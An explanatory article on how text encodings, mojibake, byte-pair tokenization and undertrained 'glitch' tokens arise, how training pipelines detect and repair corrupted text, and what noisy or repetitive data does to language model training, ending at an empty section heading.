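# Malformed text, encoding corruption and glitch tokens in language model training

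## Characters, bytes and tokens

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Much of the training text comes from the web, and some of it is garbled, with *cafÃ©* where the author typed *café*. A separate program, the tokenizer, first splits text into chunks called tokens, chosen from a fixed list called the vocabulary, so the model never works on letters directly. Some tokens in the vocabulary almost never appear in the training text. One is SolidGoldMagikarp, a Reddit username that older GPT models could not repeat when a user typed it. Researchers call a token a glitch token when it makes a model respond in a way that does not fit the input. Garbled text and glitch tokens are different problems, but both stem from the way computers store characters.

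### Text as bytes

Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. Programmers usually write a byte as two hexadecimal (base-16) digits, from 00 to FF. A character encoding is the rule that maps characters to bytes. Every text file uses an encoding, even if nobody recorded which one.

ASCII, an encoding from the 1960s, covers the English alphabet, digits and punctuation with 128 codes, half the values a byte can take. Later encodings filled the other half in incompatible ways. Latin-1 put the accented letters of Western Europe there, while others used the same byte values for Greek or Cyrillic.

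Unicode was the way out of this. It gives each character in any script a single number, its code point, which people write as "U+" and a hexadecimal number: U+0061 for *a*, U+00E9 for *é*. Version 16.0 has more than 150,000 characters in 168 scripts, as Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, report. A code point is not yet a byte, though, and something still has to turn the one into the other. On about 99% of websites that something is now UTF-8, which spends between one and four bytes on a character:

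| Code points | Bytes | Bit pattern | Typical characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| U+0000 to U+007F | 1 | 0xxxxxxx | ASCII |
| U+0080 to U+07FF | 2 | 110xxxxx 10xxxxxx | accented Latin letters, Greek, Cyrillic, Arabic |
| U+0800 to U+FFFF | 3 | 1110xxxx 10xxxxxx 10xxxxxx | most Chinese, Japanese and Korean |
| U+10000 to U+10FFFF | 4 | 11110xxx 10xxxxxx 10xxxxxx 10xxxxxx | emoji, rarer Chinese characters |

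The x's hold the bits of the code point. The opening bits of the first byte give the character's length in bytes, and every other byte in the character starts with 10, so a program that starts reading in the middle of a file can find the next character boundary within three bytes. Plain English text has the same bytes in UTF-8 as in ASCII, so encoding mistakes in English mostly affect curly quotes and dashes rather than words.

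The character *é* has code point 233, or 11101001 in binary. UTF-8 encodes it with the two-byte pattern, which has room for eleven bits. The first byte holds 00011 and the second holds 101001, giving 11000011 10101001, or C3 A9 in hexadecimal. If a program reads these bytes as Latin-1, where every byte is one character, C3 becomes *Ã* and A9 becomes *©*, so the reader sees *Ã©*. This is mojibake (a Japanese word), garbled text that appears when a program reads bytes with a different encoding from the one used to write them.

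At this point no byte has changed, and reopening the file with the right encoding displays the text correctly. But if the program saves the displayed text as UTF-8, *Ã* and *©* take two bytes each, and the file then contains C3 83 C2 A9. These bytes are valid UTF-8 for the wrong two characters, and misreading them again would garble the text further.

Reading Latin-1 text as UTF-8 does more harm than reading UTF-8 as Latin-1, which produces mojibake. Latin-1 stores *é* as the single byte E9. In UTF-8 that byte can only start a three-byte character, so the sequence is invalid if a space or a plain letter follows. Most software then shows the replacement character, U+FFFD, a question mark in a black diamond. If someone saves the text in that state, the original byte can't be recovered from the replacement character, whereas mojibake often keeps enough information to be reversed.

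### Building a vocabulary

A model could work directly on bytes, since 256 symbols cover any text. But a model can take only so much input at once, and Karpathy and Turgutlu (2025) point out in *Let’s Build the GPT Tokenizer* that raw bytes use up that room very quickly. Unicode characters would give shorter sequences, but they would require a vocabulary of about 150,000 symbols that grows with new versions of the standard. A vocabulary of whole words would be worse, because people keep coining new ones.

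The usual compromise is byte-pair encoding (BPE), a data compression method from 1994. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to split rare words into reusable pieces, and in 2019 OpenAI applied it to the bytes of UTF-8 text for GPT-2. Pickled ML's *Finding Optimal Tokenizers* (2026) still describes BPE as the dominant technique.

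The procedure is short. Start with the single bytes as the vocabulary. Count every pair of neighbouring symbols in a sample of text, turn the most frequent pair into a new token, replace the pair with that token wherever it occurs, and count again. Jurafsky and Martin run it on a six-word corpus:

*set new new renew reset renew*

Each space belongs to the word after it (the dot below stands for a space), and merges cannot cross word boundaries. All the characters are ASCII, so each is one byte, and the corpus starts with 29 symbols.

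| Merge | Pair | Count | New token | Corpus length afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n + e | 4 | ne | 25 |
| 2 | ne + w | 4 | new | 21 |
| 3 | · + r | 3 | ·r | 18 |
| 4 | ·r + e | 3 | ·re | 15 |
| 5 | · + new | 2 | ·new | 13 |
| 6 | ·re + new | 2 | ·renew | 11 |
| 7 | s + e | 2 | se | 9 |
| 8 | se + t | 2 | set | 7 |

Some of these steps involve ties between equally frequent pairs. For example, *e* + *w* also occurs four times at the start, and merging it first would have led to slightly different tokens. After eight merges, the corpus is split into set, ·new, ·new, ·renew, ·re, set, ·renew.

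BPE never removes a token once it has added it. The tokens *ne*, *new*, *·r* and *se* are still in the vocabulary, but none of them occurs in the finished corpus because longer tokens have replaced every instance. Some leftover tokens can still be useful. For example, *new* without a space can form part of *anew*. Others have no such use. Sennrich and colleagues report in a footnote that their vocabulary contained *safeguar*, which had been merged into *safeguard* everywhere in their training text and never appeared when they tested their system.

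Thirteen of the 256 byte values (C0, C1, and F5 to FF) cannot occur in valid UTF-8, so a tokenizer that starts from all 256 has thirteen tokens that correctly encoded text will never use. Land and Bartolo (2024) use these bytes as ready-made examples of untrained tokens in *Fishing for Magikarp*, the main survey of such tokens.

To split new text, the tokenizer applies the merges in the order it learned them, regardless of how often each pair occurs in that text. The same text therefore always gives the same token sequence, called its canonical tokenization, even though other token sequences would spell the same bytes. For example, *·renew* could also be written as *·re* followed by *new*.

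Real vocabularies work the same way with far more merges. GPT-2's has 50,257 entries: 256 bytes, 50,000 merges and one end-of-document marker. GPT-4o's has about 200,000. Each entry has a number, and the model processes only these numbers. For example, " the" is 290 and " token" is 6602 in GPT-5's tokenizer (Pickled ML).

Developers build the tokenizer once, before they train the model, and often from different text than the model is trained on. The tokenizer's text is usually a smaller sample, and its mixture may differ on purpose. Karpathy and Turgutlu give the example of including more Japanese, which produces more Japanese tokens, so Japanese text takes up shorter sequences and more of it fits in the model's limited input. Other developers reuse an existing tokenizer. GPT-J and Phi-2, for example, use GPT-2's. Either way, a string gets a token because it was frequent in the tokenizer's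 text, and BPE does not check whether the string also appears in the model's training text.

### What the model does with token numbers

Token numbers are arbitrary labels, and the fact that 290 is less than 6602 tells the model nothing useful about those tokens. The model therefore keeps a table with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Each row is a list of numbers, called the token's input embedding, which the model looks up whenever the token appears in the input. At the other end of the network, the model uses a second set, the output embeddings, to score each token as a candidate for what comes next. Both sets start out random or nearly so, and anything the model learns about a token's meaning apart from its context has to get into these rows through training.

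Training consists of prediction. The developers take the pretraining corpus, the large body of text for this first stage, and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. The network, nearly always a design called the transformer, condenses the preceding tokens into a list of numbers *h*. The probability of token *i* then depends on how well *h* matches that token's output embedding *e*:

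$$p_i = \frac{\exp(h \cdot e_i)}{\sum_j \exp(h \cdot e_j)}$$

The training procedure compares the prediction with the token that really came next and adjusts the model's numbers so that this token would have scored a little higher. This affects the two tables differently. Every token appears in the denominator, so every output embedding changes at every step, and training repeatedly pushes a token that is never the right answer towards low scores. An input embedding is corrected only when its token is in the current text. If the token never appears, its row stays at its starting values or, under a common setting called weight decay, shrinks towards zero. Some models use one table for both input and output, and they behave differently. Karpathy and Turgutlu compare a row that was never corrected to unallocated memory in a C program, which contains values that nobody put there. A token that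 occurred rarely or never in training is called an undertrained token.

Jurafsky and Martin stress the limits of a model trained only to predict the next word. Such a model may well answer a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers therefore add a later stage, post-training, to turn the model into an assistant. The usual method, which Vu (2026) explains to students in *Instruction tuning & alignment*, begins with supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers, followed by reinforcement learning, which strengthens the kinds of answer that score well. Post-training includes safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, among other things. Safety training uses the same vocabulary as pretraining, plus perhaps a few special tokens that mark whose turn it is in a conversation. Sample conversations are unlikely to contain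 an obscure username or a scrap of code, so a token that pretraining left untrained will probably remain untrained after safety training.

### Token lists that only look corrupted

A tokenizer's output can look exactly like mojibake even when the text is intact. A user on the forum of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and tokenizers, described an example in the thread *Inconsistent, mojibaked tokenization in some but not all Huggingface tokenizers*. The user had split texts in ten languages with several models' tokenizers. The English token lists looked fine, but in the Chinese ones, every tokenizer except the one for Google's Gemma showed the character 這 as *éĢĻ*. The user suspected an encoding fault. Someone replied that they had run similar text through several other tokenizers and converted the token numbers back, which recovered the original Chinese every time.

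The strange letters in a byte-level tokenizer's vocabulary file stand for bytes. Each token is a string of bytes, and many bytes have no printable form, so GPT-2's code assigns a visible character to each of the 256 bytes. According to a comment in LiBai, a model-training library that contains the same function, spaces and control characters would cause problems for the BPE code. The source of *aprender-serve 0.51.0*, a program for running models, describes the scheme: bytes that are printable in Latin-1 stand for themselves, and the other 68 are assigned the characters from U+0100 to U+0143. The space becomes *Ġ*, which is why English token lists contain many entries like *Ġthe*. The bytes of 這 are E9 80 99, which become *é*, *Ģ* and *Ļ*.

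For a correctly stored *é*, bytes C3 A9, the stand-ins are *Ã* and *©*, so the letter looks the same in a token list as a misread *é* does on a web page. Decoding distinguishes the two. The correctly stored letter decodes to *é*. Text that really contains the saved misreading has the bytes C3 83 C2 A9, appears in the token list as *ÃĥÂ©*, and decodes to *Ã©*. A developer training a tokenizer for Amharic reported unreadable output in *ByteLevelBPETokenizer output seems weird* and was told that this is "totally expected behavior".

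### Two faults

Corrupted text is a fault in the corpus that makes the model train on strings no author meant to write. It can also cause undertrained tokens, which are a fault in the vocabulary and can arise even if every document is clean. If a garbled string is frequent enough in the tokenizer's training text, BPE gives it a token. That token stays untrained if the model's own training text lacks the string, either because somebody cleaned the text or because it came from a different source. Land and Bartolo found a likely case in Yi 9B, a Chinese-English model whose vocabulary includes *nConsequently* and *nInterestingly*. They suspect that some program mishandled the line breaks (written as \n in code) in the tokenizer's training text.

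Most glitch tokens seem to come from sources other than text-processing errors, which account for only a few of the examples in Land and Bartolo's lists for more than twenty models. Usernames, names from program code and leftover merge pieces are much more common, and several long tokens in one code model come from a single document. The vocabulary also doesn't fully determine which tokens are glitch tokens. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) compared Llama 2 models of different sizes, which share one tokenizer, and found only 1,070 glitch tokens in common, an overlap of about 34%.

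## How text becomes corrupted and reaches training data

A crawler receives a web page as bytes, usually with a label that names their encoding. The web server can send the label in a header, or the page's author can write it into the HTML. If the label is missing or wrong, the program that extracts the text has to guess the encoding from the bytes.

An encoding detector can recognise UTF-8 with confidence because text in another encoding almost never follows UTF-8's rules about which byte may come after which. A badly written detector that skips this check may choose Latin-1 and turn *München* into *MÃ¼nchen*. The older single-byte encodings offer no such check, because nearly every sequence of bytes is valid in all of them. The byte E9 is *é* in Latin-1 and *й* in Windows-1251, a Cyrillic encoding, so a detector has to rely on letter frequencies and typical spellings, which provide little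 evidence on a short page.

### What can be undone

| Fault | Example | Can anyone restore the text? |
|---|---|---|
| UTF-8 read as a single-byte encoding | *é* → *Ã©* | Yes, if every byte survives |
| One single-byte encoding read as another | *é* → *й* | Yes, but only after working out which two encodings were involved |
| Replacement character in place of bad bytes | *é* → � | No |
| Loss of control characters from mojibake | *é* → *ÃÂ©* | Rarely by a fixed rule |
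| Bad extraction from a PDF | Arabic → strings of *i*, *j* and *l* | Only from the PDF itself |
| Misread scan | *home* → *hone* | Only by guessing or scanning again |

A program undoes mojibake by reversing the steps that caused it. *Fun with mismatched encodings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the example of the em dash, which UTF-8 stores as the bytes E2 80 94. Software that reads these bytes as Windows-1252 displays *â*, *€* and a closing curly quote. Windows-1252 is Microsoft's variant of Latin-1, with curly quotes, dashes and the euro sign at byte values 80 to 9F, where Latin-1 has invisible control characters. Encoding the three displayed characters as Windows-1252 gives E2 80 94 again, and decoding those bytes as UTF-8 gives the dash.

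This only works if all three bytes are still there, and routine processing often loses one. Windows-1252 leaves five byte values unassigned, including 9D, the last byte of a closing curly quote in UTF-8, so some programs drop it. Tidying up spaces can do similar damage. The letter *à* is C3 A0 in UTF-8, which Latin-1 displays as *Ã* and a non-breaking space. If a cleaning script replaces that with an ordinary space, the bytes become C3 20, which is not valid UTF-8. Removing control characters can also make text unrecoverable. An *é* misread twice becomes *Ã*, the control character 83, *Â* and *©*, and without the control character its bytes no longer decode. *LAMB* (2026), a language model for Latin, includes both steps in its data preparation, as many projects do. Both are safe only after misread text has been repaired.

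A control character can also be a remnant of real punctuation. The same LessWrong post investigates a bookseller's site where dashes appeared as the astrological symbol ☋. The most likely explanation is that someone deleted every other byte of text stored in UTF-16, an encoding that represents the em dash as 20 14. This leaves English letters intact but reduces the dash to 14, an old teletype control code, which a font on the reader's computer drew as ☋. A pipeline that strips control characters would delete the dash entirely.

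The replacement character can itself become mojibake. Its UTF-8 bytes are EF BF BD, which display as *ï¿½* when read as Latin-1. Two replacement characters in a row display as *锟斤拷* when read as GBK, an older Chinese encoding. Repairing either string restores only the replacement characters, not the original text.

The PDF format describes how a page should look, so it stores single characters with their positions, and a program extracting the text has to work out the words, lines and reading order. In *GlotCC*, a web corpus for more than a thousand languages, Kargaran, Yvon and Schütze (2024) found Arabic PDFs that had come out as Latin gibberish full of the letters *i*, *j* and *l*. Scanned books go through optical character recognition (OCR), software that identifies letters in an image, and its mistakes can look like ordinary words. *Cleaning Dirty Books* (2021) found scanning errors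 such as "He returned hone" in hundreds of books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. In other scanned books, the software had read question marks as the letter P. The paper's correction method introduced some new errors but fixed more than six times as many.

These sources matter more now than they did a few years ago. Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025) says the company turned to PDFs after it had "effectively exhausted" the ordinary web pages in Common Crawl, the free web archive that supplies most public training corpora. Newer OCR systems are AI models, and they sometimes write the same passage over and over. *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026), which describes a Slovene model, deletes paragraphs of more than 15,000 characters from such output and keeps only the first copy of any paragraph that occurs more than 100 times in a document.

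### Repeated misreading

Some corrupted text grows each time a program handles it. For example, a non-breaking space (U+00A0), which web pages use to keep two words on one line, is stored in UTF-8 as the bytes C2 A0. The text grows each time a program reads the file as Latin-1 and saves the result as UTF-8.

Reading text as Latin-1 turns each byte into the character with the same number. Saving the result as UTF-8 then turns each character from 80 to FF (all numbers here are hexadecimal) into two bytes. Characters from 80 to BF become C2 followed by the same number, and characters from C0 to FF become C3 followed by the number minus 40. The sequence contains no ASCII characters, which would stay at one byte each, so its length doubles exactly.

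| Round | Characters (invisible ones as hex in parentheses) | Visible letters | Bytes after saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (A0) | none | 2 |
| 1 | Â (A0) | Â | 4 |
| 2 | Ã (82) Â (A0) | ÃÂ | 8 |
| 3 | Ã (83) Â (82) Ã (82) Â (A0) | ÃÂÃÂ | 16 |
| 4 | 16 characters in the same pattern | ÃÂÃÂÃÂÃÂ | 32 |

After *n* rounds there are 2ⁿ characters and 2ⁿ⁺¹ bytes. From the first round on, the text alternates between a letter and an invisible character. Saving encodes the letter with a first byte of C3 and the invisible character with a first byte of C2, so the next reading shows *Ã*, an invisible character, *Â* and another invisible character. If a program later removes the control characters, an unbroken run of *ÃÂ* remains, 2ⁿ⁻¹ letters long.

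Long runs of alternating *Ã* and *Â* mean that the control characters survived until late in the process. If a program had stripped them after every round, each existing letter would have become *Ã*, and the run would have grown by one letter a round: *ÃÂ*, *ÃÃÂ*, *ÃÃÃÂ*. Long alternating runs also point to true Latin-1, because Windows-1252 would have shown the bytes 82 and 83 as visible characters.

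Three pages on archive.org, the Internet Archive's site, contain about 200,000 of these letters. Almost all of them are in the description of a recording of *Ave Maria*, where an apostrophe should be. The visible run is 196,609 characters long and consists of 32,768 copies of *ÃÂ*, one *¢*, and another 65,536 copies of *ÃÂ*.

A curly apostrophe accounts for this exactly. Its bytes are E2 80 99, so it starts with three bytes instead of two. In the second round, E2 splits into C3 and A2, and A2 is the visible character *¢*, which every later round preserves. After *n* rounds (from the second on) the number of visible characters is

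$$3 \cdot 2^{\,n-2} + 1$$

With *n* = 18, the apostrophe becomes 196,609 visible characters, and the *¢* falls in the right place, a third of the way along. Including control characters, the text would take up 786,432 bytes. Nobody has established which program was responsible, but a web form that misread its own text on every save would produce this result after eighteen saves.

The visible run doesn't show which character the writer typed, because an em dash or an opening quote also starts with the bytes E2 80 and differs only in its last byte, which ends up among the invisible characters. A reader can tell that it was an apostrophe only from the surrounding sentence. Pages like these probably explain why GPT-2's vocabulary has tokens for runs of *ÃÂ*.

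### How common corruption is

There is no good estimate of the overall rate of encoding damage in training corpora. Each existing figure covers one crawl, one kind of source or a broader category of junk text.

The National Library of Norway found corrupted text while collecting data for Nordic language models. In *Character encoding errors in old dumps*, de la Rosa (2021) reported to Common Crawl that its spring 2013 crawl was full of errors that no choice of encoding could fix, because the original bytes were gone. After near-duplicates were removed, excluding the damaged documents reduced the Danish text from 3.8 to 3.1 gigabytes (18%). Norwegian lost 19%, Swedish 14%, and Icelandic, which had only 365 megabytes, 28%. These percentages count whole documents, though most characters in a damaged document were presumably fine.

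Common Crawl's Sebastian Nagel replied the same day and explained the cause. The organisation publishes each crawl as raw pages (WARC files) and as plain text (WET files). Until November 2016, a bug kept encoding detection from working when WARC files were converted to WET, so the text of pages in encodings other than UTF-8 came out damaged. The WARC files still have the original bytes, so a corpus builder can recover the Norwegian text by extracting it again from them, but not from the WET files that the library had used.

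Crawls from that period are still in use. *Olmo 3* (2025), a family of open models, draws on 104 Common Crawl releases, starting with the same one from 2013. Whether the old bug affects a corpus depends on which of the two formats its builders start from. According to Hugging Face, many datasets start from the WET text.

Audits of finished corpora usually count encoding errors together with other junk. For *Quality at a Glance*, published in 2022, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues had 51 volunteers label samples of up to 100 lines from each of 205 corpora in five public collections. One label, for lines that were not language, covered both part numbers and broken text, such as a supposed Kurdish translation of "organic peanut butter" that consisted of replacement characters and question marks.

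| Collection | Not language, average over languages | Not language, weighted by corpus size |
|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | 31.4% | 10.5% |
| mC4 | 11.4% | 5.0% |
| OSCAR | 6.5% | 0.8% |
| WikiMatrix | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| ParaCrawl | 1.1% | 0.7% |

The gap between the two columns suggests that small languages fare much worse than large ones. But the auditors deliberately favoured small corpora, so the averages do not describe the collections as a whole. The share due to encoding errors could be anywhere below these figures.

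*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a corpus of Polish from before 1918, includes a hand check of twenty scanned passages from twelve Internet Archive documents. The researchers corrected 0.68% of the characters in eleven of the passages, which affected about one word in twenty. The other nine were too garbled to correct. The 0.68% error rate therefore applies only to text that was legible enough to correct, and twelve documents are too few to say much about scans in general.

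### Repairing mojibake with ftfy

The standard repair tool is ftfy ("fixes text for you"), a Python library. It looks for combinations of characters that are common in mojibake and rare in real writing. If it finds any, it converts the text back into bytes using an encoding that probably caused the error, then tests whether those bytes are valid UTF-8. If they are, it decodes them as UTF-8 and repeats the process, so it can undo several layers of misreading.

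The last two characters of *cafÃ©* convert to the bytes C3 A9, which are valid UTF-8, so ftfy changes them to *é*. The *é* in a correct *café* converts to the single byte E9, which is not valid UTF-8 on its own, so a change there would fail the same test.

According to its documentation, ftfy can undo misreadings in ten single-byte encodings: Latin-1, six Windows encodings, the Central European ISO-8859-2, and two from old Macs and PCs. It also repairs Windows-1252 text misread as Latin-1. It does not attempt other mix-ups between single-byte encodings, because too many explanations would fit the same text. The developers prioritize a low rate of false alarms. They tried adding cp850, another old PC encoding, but dropped it because it damaged some good text and they found no real text that it repaired.

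The ftfy library also cannot repair damage from the older Chinese, Japanese and Korean encodings, such as Shift-JIS and GB18030. These mostly use two bytes for a character, and in GB18030 almost any pair of high bytes is a valid character. Checking whether text decodes without error works for UTF-8 but reveals very little about these encodings, because the same bytes may be valid in several of them and give different characters in each.

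The opposite mistake, reading UTF-8 as a Chinese encoding, is hard to notice because it produces real Chinese characters, and recognizing that their order is senseless takes some knowledge of the language. Bytes can also be lost, because most Chinese characters take three bytes in UTF-8 and a program that reads them in pairs may have one left over, which it drops or replaces. Correctly stored Chinese text causes no problems for ftfy.

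### What the pipelines do

C4, the corpus that Google built from Common Crawl for its T5 model, supplied many later projects with their quality filters. Kargaran and colleagues reuse several of its rules, which flag:

- pages with very few lines
- the placeholder text "lorem ipsum"
- curly brackets, a sign of program code
- mentions of JavaScript
- privacy and cookie notices

None of these filters checks encoding, so an article full of *Ã©* could pass them all. The multilingual version, mC4, also required pages to have at least three lines of 200 or more characters and excluded pages containing blocklisted words.

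FineWeb, Hugging Face's English corpus from 2024, avoids the old WET bug by extracting its text from the raw pages. The Pile, an English corpus from 2020, did the same for its Common Crawl portion. Hugging Face says extraction is one of the most expensive steps and considers the ready-made WET text a reasonable compromise for teams with less money, so WET text will probably remain in training data.

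FineWeb2, the multilingual successor to FineWeb, addresses encoding damage when it sorts pages by language (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025). It uses GlotLID, a language classifier from the GlotCC team. An ordinary classifier has to assign every page to some language, even if the page is gibberish. GlotLID has extra labels for six kinds of noise: misrendered PDFs, text with a space between all the letters, binary files, Latin mojibake, Arabic mojibake, and text full of replacement characters. To get training examples, its developers searched Google for strings such as *áàãà* and randomly inserted replacement characters into clean text. None of the six labels is for mojibake made up of Cyrillic or Chinese characters.

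The general rules require a document to have between 50 and 100,000 words, at most one symbol for every ten words, and at least two very common words of its language. They also limit average word length and the share of words without letters, with limits that vary by language. According to Hugging Face's *FineWeb 2* page, the developers left out C4's filters, which seemed to make the resulting models worse, and ran ftfy over the text in the last step, after language identification and filtering.

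That order affects languages differently. A garbled French article has a good chance of passing the filters and reaching ftfy, because common words such as *de* and *les* are plain ASCII and stay intact. In a Russian article with the same fault, every letter is wrong and no common word is intact, so the filters are likely to discard it before ftfy can repair it. The same is true of Greek, Arabic and Hindi. Nobody has published a count of the repairable documents that pipelines lose this way.

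Small languages have a different problem: garbage from elsewhere ends up in their corpora. Many classifiers, GlotLID included, squeeze all possible letter sequences into a limited number of slots, so an unfamiliar sequence can share a slot with one from a real language. Rare languages suffer most from such errors, as a formula in the FineWeb2 paper makes clear:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{x \cdot \text{recall}}{x \cdot \text{recall} + (1-x) \cdot \text{fpr}}$$

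Precision is the share of pages labelled as a language that are really in that language. It depends on the language's true share of the crawl, the share of its pages that the classifier finds (recall), and the share of all other pages that the classifier wrongly labels as that language (the false positive rate). If one page in a million is in the language, and the classifier finds every one but also mislabels one in 100,000 of the rest, only about 9% of the resulting corpus will be in the right language. Penedo and colleagues apply this calculation to confusion between related languages, but it works the same way for garbled pages. *Language ID in the Wild* (2020), an early large-scale attempt, crawled about 100 billion documents with a classifier for 224 languages, and for most of those languages the result was too noisy to use.

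Some newer projects add repairs for a single language. The Slovene pipeline runs a general tool for badly encoded characters and then a corrector for *č*, *š* and *ž*, which replaces forms such as a stray accent followed by *c*. Someone who knows which letters tend to break has to write such rules, so a pipeline for a thousand languages can hardly include them for every language.

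## What corrupted text does to a model trained on it

Some garbled text gets past every filter, so models train on it. Researchers usually measure the harm by the loss, the quantity that training is designed to reduce. The loss is the average of −ln *p* over all the tokens in a text, where *p* is the probability the model gave each token based on the tokens before it. Guessing at random among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8. A small GPT-2 trained on web text reaches about 2.9, which corresponds to a typical probability of 5.5% for the right token.

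### Adding noise on purpose

In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (2025), Ru, Xie and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on OpenWebText, an English corpus of 8 billion tokens. They mixed in random tokens until noise made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the data, then tested the models on clean text. Compared with training without noise, the loss was only 0.2% higher with 5% noise and about 1% higher with 20%. After 100,000 training steps, a model with 774 million parameters had a loss of 2.83 with 5% noise and 2.82 without.

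A short calculation shows why the effect is so small. Imagine a model that cannot tell noise from text. With 5% noise, the best it can do is hedge by reserving 5% of the probability in every prediction for random tokens. The right token in a clean sentence then gets about 95% of its former probability, and the loss rises by

$$-\ln(0.95) \approx 0.051$$

That rise is 1.8% of 2.9, well below 5%. With 20% noise, the rise is 0.223, or 7.7%. The measured increases are roughly one-eighth as large because a real model can recognise noise.

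A model needs very little text to tell clean text from random noise. A typical token has a 5.5% chance of appearing where it does in ordinary text, but only about a 1 in 50,000 chance in random noise. Seeing one such token therefore multiplies the odds that the text is clean by about 2,800, from 19 to 1 at the start to more than 50,000 to 1. After that, the model gains practically nothing by allowing for noise in the rest of the sequence, which was 1,024 tokens long in this experiment. Some of the remaining increase comes from seeing less clean text in the same number of steps, and the gap shrank when Ru and colleagues allowed for that.

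Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found direct evidence for this explanation. They took 670 million tokens of unfiltered Common Crawl text and added twice as much text from other web documents, with the words in random order. A model with 330 million parameters reached a lower loss than one trained without the shuffled documents. But this advantage disappeared on the first token of a document, where nothing yet reveals whether the words are in order.

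In the same experiments, the effect of shuffled text depended on model size. A model with 15 million parameters did worse with any amount of it. At 330 million parameters, after about 11 billion tokens of training, every mixture beat the original data except the largest, which had eight times as much shuffled text as normal text. Shuffled documents still contain information, since related words such as "France" and "Paris" remain close together. Mohri and colleagues also tested adding documents made of random letter strings, which contain no information, and the gap relative to the original data again narrowed as models grew. They suggest that a large model can process junk in components that do not interfere with the rest, while a small model has to use the same components for both. They prove this for a much simpler linear model.

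Ru and colleagues have a theory of their own, which treats noise as a trade-off. Let α be the share of noise, and let *p_c* and *p_n* be the typical probabilities that a model trained on clean text gives to the right token in clean text and in noise. Suppose that giving up a little probability ε on clean text gains ε/*k* on noise. The trade lowers the total loss only if

$$\alpha\, p_c > (1-\alpha)\, k\, p_n$$

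Random tokens are so hard to predict that *k* is large, and the trade is rarely worthwhile. The formula also implies that more predictable noise does less damage. In a test of this, noise drawn from a narrow range of token IDs did raise the loss on clean text less.

A low loss does not guarantee good results on other tasks, though the evidence of harm here is weak. On four text classification tests, average accuracy was 71.2% without noise and 71.3% with 20% random noise. The paper's warning of a 1.5% drop in accuracy is based only on the model trained on the more predictable noise, with a simple linear classifier reading its output. The drop vanished with a slightly larger classifier.

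Random tokens are also a poor imitation of mojibake. Ru and colleagues appended the noise to the corpus as one block, so nearly every training sequence was either all noise or all clean. Mojibake often sits in the middle of a readable sentence, where the model can't ignore the whole passage. But mojibake is also far more regular than random tokens, since *Ã©* stands for *é* wherever it occurs, and a model can learn it as another spelling.

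### Junk and stored facts

Loss is an average over all tokens, and few of them state a rare fact, so a model could forget many facts with hardly any change in its loss. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, directly measured how much factual information models store. They trained GPT-2-style models on biographies of invented people with random birthdays, home towns, universities and employers. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times.

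They then filled seven-eighths of the training text with junk. In most runs, the junk was biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million other invented people, few of whom appeared often enough for the model to learn anything about them.

| Times each useful fact appeared | Junk | Useful facts stored, compared with 100 appearances and no junk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | random biographies | as little as 1/20 |
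| 300 | random biographies | about 1/3 |
| 600 | random biographies | about 2/3 |
| 1,000 | random biographies | about 3/4 |
| 100 | the same 1,000 people again and again | no loss |
| 100 | random biographies, with a marker on useful text | about 1/2 |
| 300 | random biographies, with a marker on useful text | no loss |

The random biographies were written just like the useful ones, so nothing in the text showed which to memorise. Adding a marker to the start of each useful passage removed most of the harm, and Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a web address such as wikipedia.org could serve as the marker in a real corpus.

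Nobody has repeated this experiment with garbled text. Mojibake should resemble the harmless cases in the table more than the harmful ones, because it is easy to recognise and often repetitive. Scanning errors may be more harmful, because a misread date or surname looks like a correct one.

### Repeated text and loss spikes

Text that repeats the same few tokens without a break can disrupt training. The disruption appears as a loss spike, which is a sudden jump in the loss. The gradient, the set of corrections that training computes at each step, often jumps first.

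*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes an investigation of such spikes during the development of OLMo 2, the Allen Institute for AI's predecessor to Olmo 3. The previous OLMo model had suffered from them often. The team found many long runs of repeated n-grams (sequences of *n* tokens) in the training batches where spikes occurred, so they deleted every document in which a sequence of 1 to 13 tokens repeated 32 or more times in a row. The training software also ignores the loss on any such run that remains. In a comparison of two training runs, this eliminated many of the gradient spikes, but not all.

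The filter targets repetition of any origin, so it would catch the long runs of *ÃÂ* on archive.org but not an article with a few scattered instances of *Ã©*. For program code, the team added a rule against files that are in binary format or mostly numbers. This rule discards a document if one word makes up more than 30% of it, or if two words together make up more than half.

Repetition does not always cause a spike. Walsh and colleagues found that the same sequence of text can cause one in a larger model but not in a smaller one, or in one ordering of the data but not after reshuffling. Changes to the model also reduced spikes. In a test designed to provoke them, new starting values for the parameters cut the share of steps with extreme gradients from 0.40% to 0.03%.

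*Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Ling models, also attributes spikes to a combination of the data and the state of training at that moment. Spikes that last a few steps do little harm, but longer ones can push test results close to random guessing. When the Ling team's software detects a spike, it skips the update and randomly puts the data back into a later batch. Reusing the data only makes sense if the same text is usually harmless at another time.

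*Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two loss spikes near the start of training a code model on more than 10 trillion tokens. The developers traced both to sequences with very little variety, such as a single token repeated 8,192 times, and removed all sequences with fewer than 82 different tokens. Some exact duplicates remained because long repetitive documents had produced identical chunks. The duplicates caused small, regular dips in the loss but had no measurable effect on training, so the developers left them in.

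AI-based OCR may produce more such text when it gets stuck in repetitive loops. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), this happens especially on blank or unclear pages. Some loops count upwards, which makes every line different, so the developers mask the digits before checking for repetition. They also have to avoid filtering out documents whose structure is legitimately repetitive.

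### What filtering experiments measure

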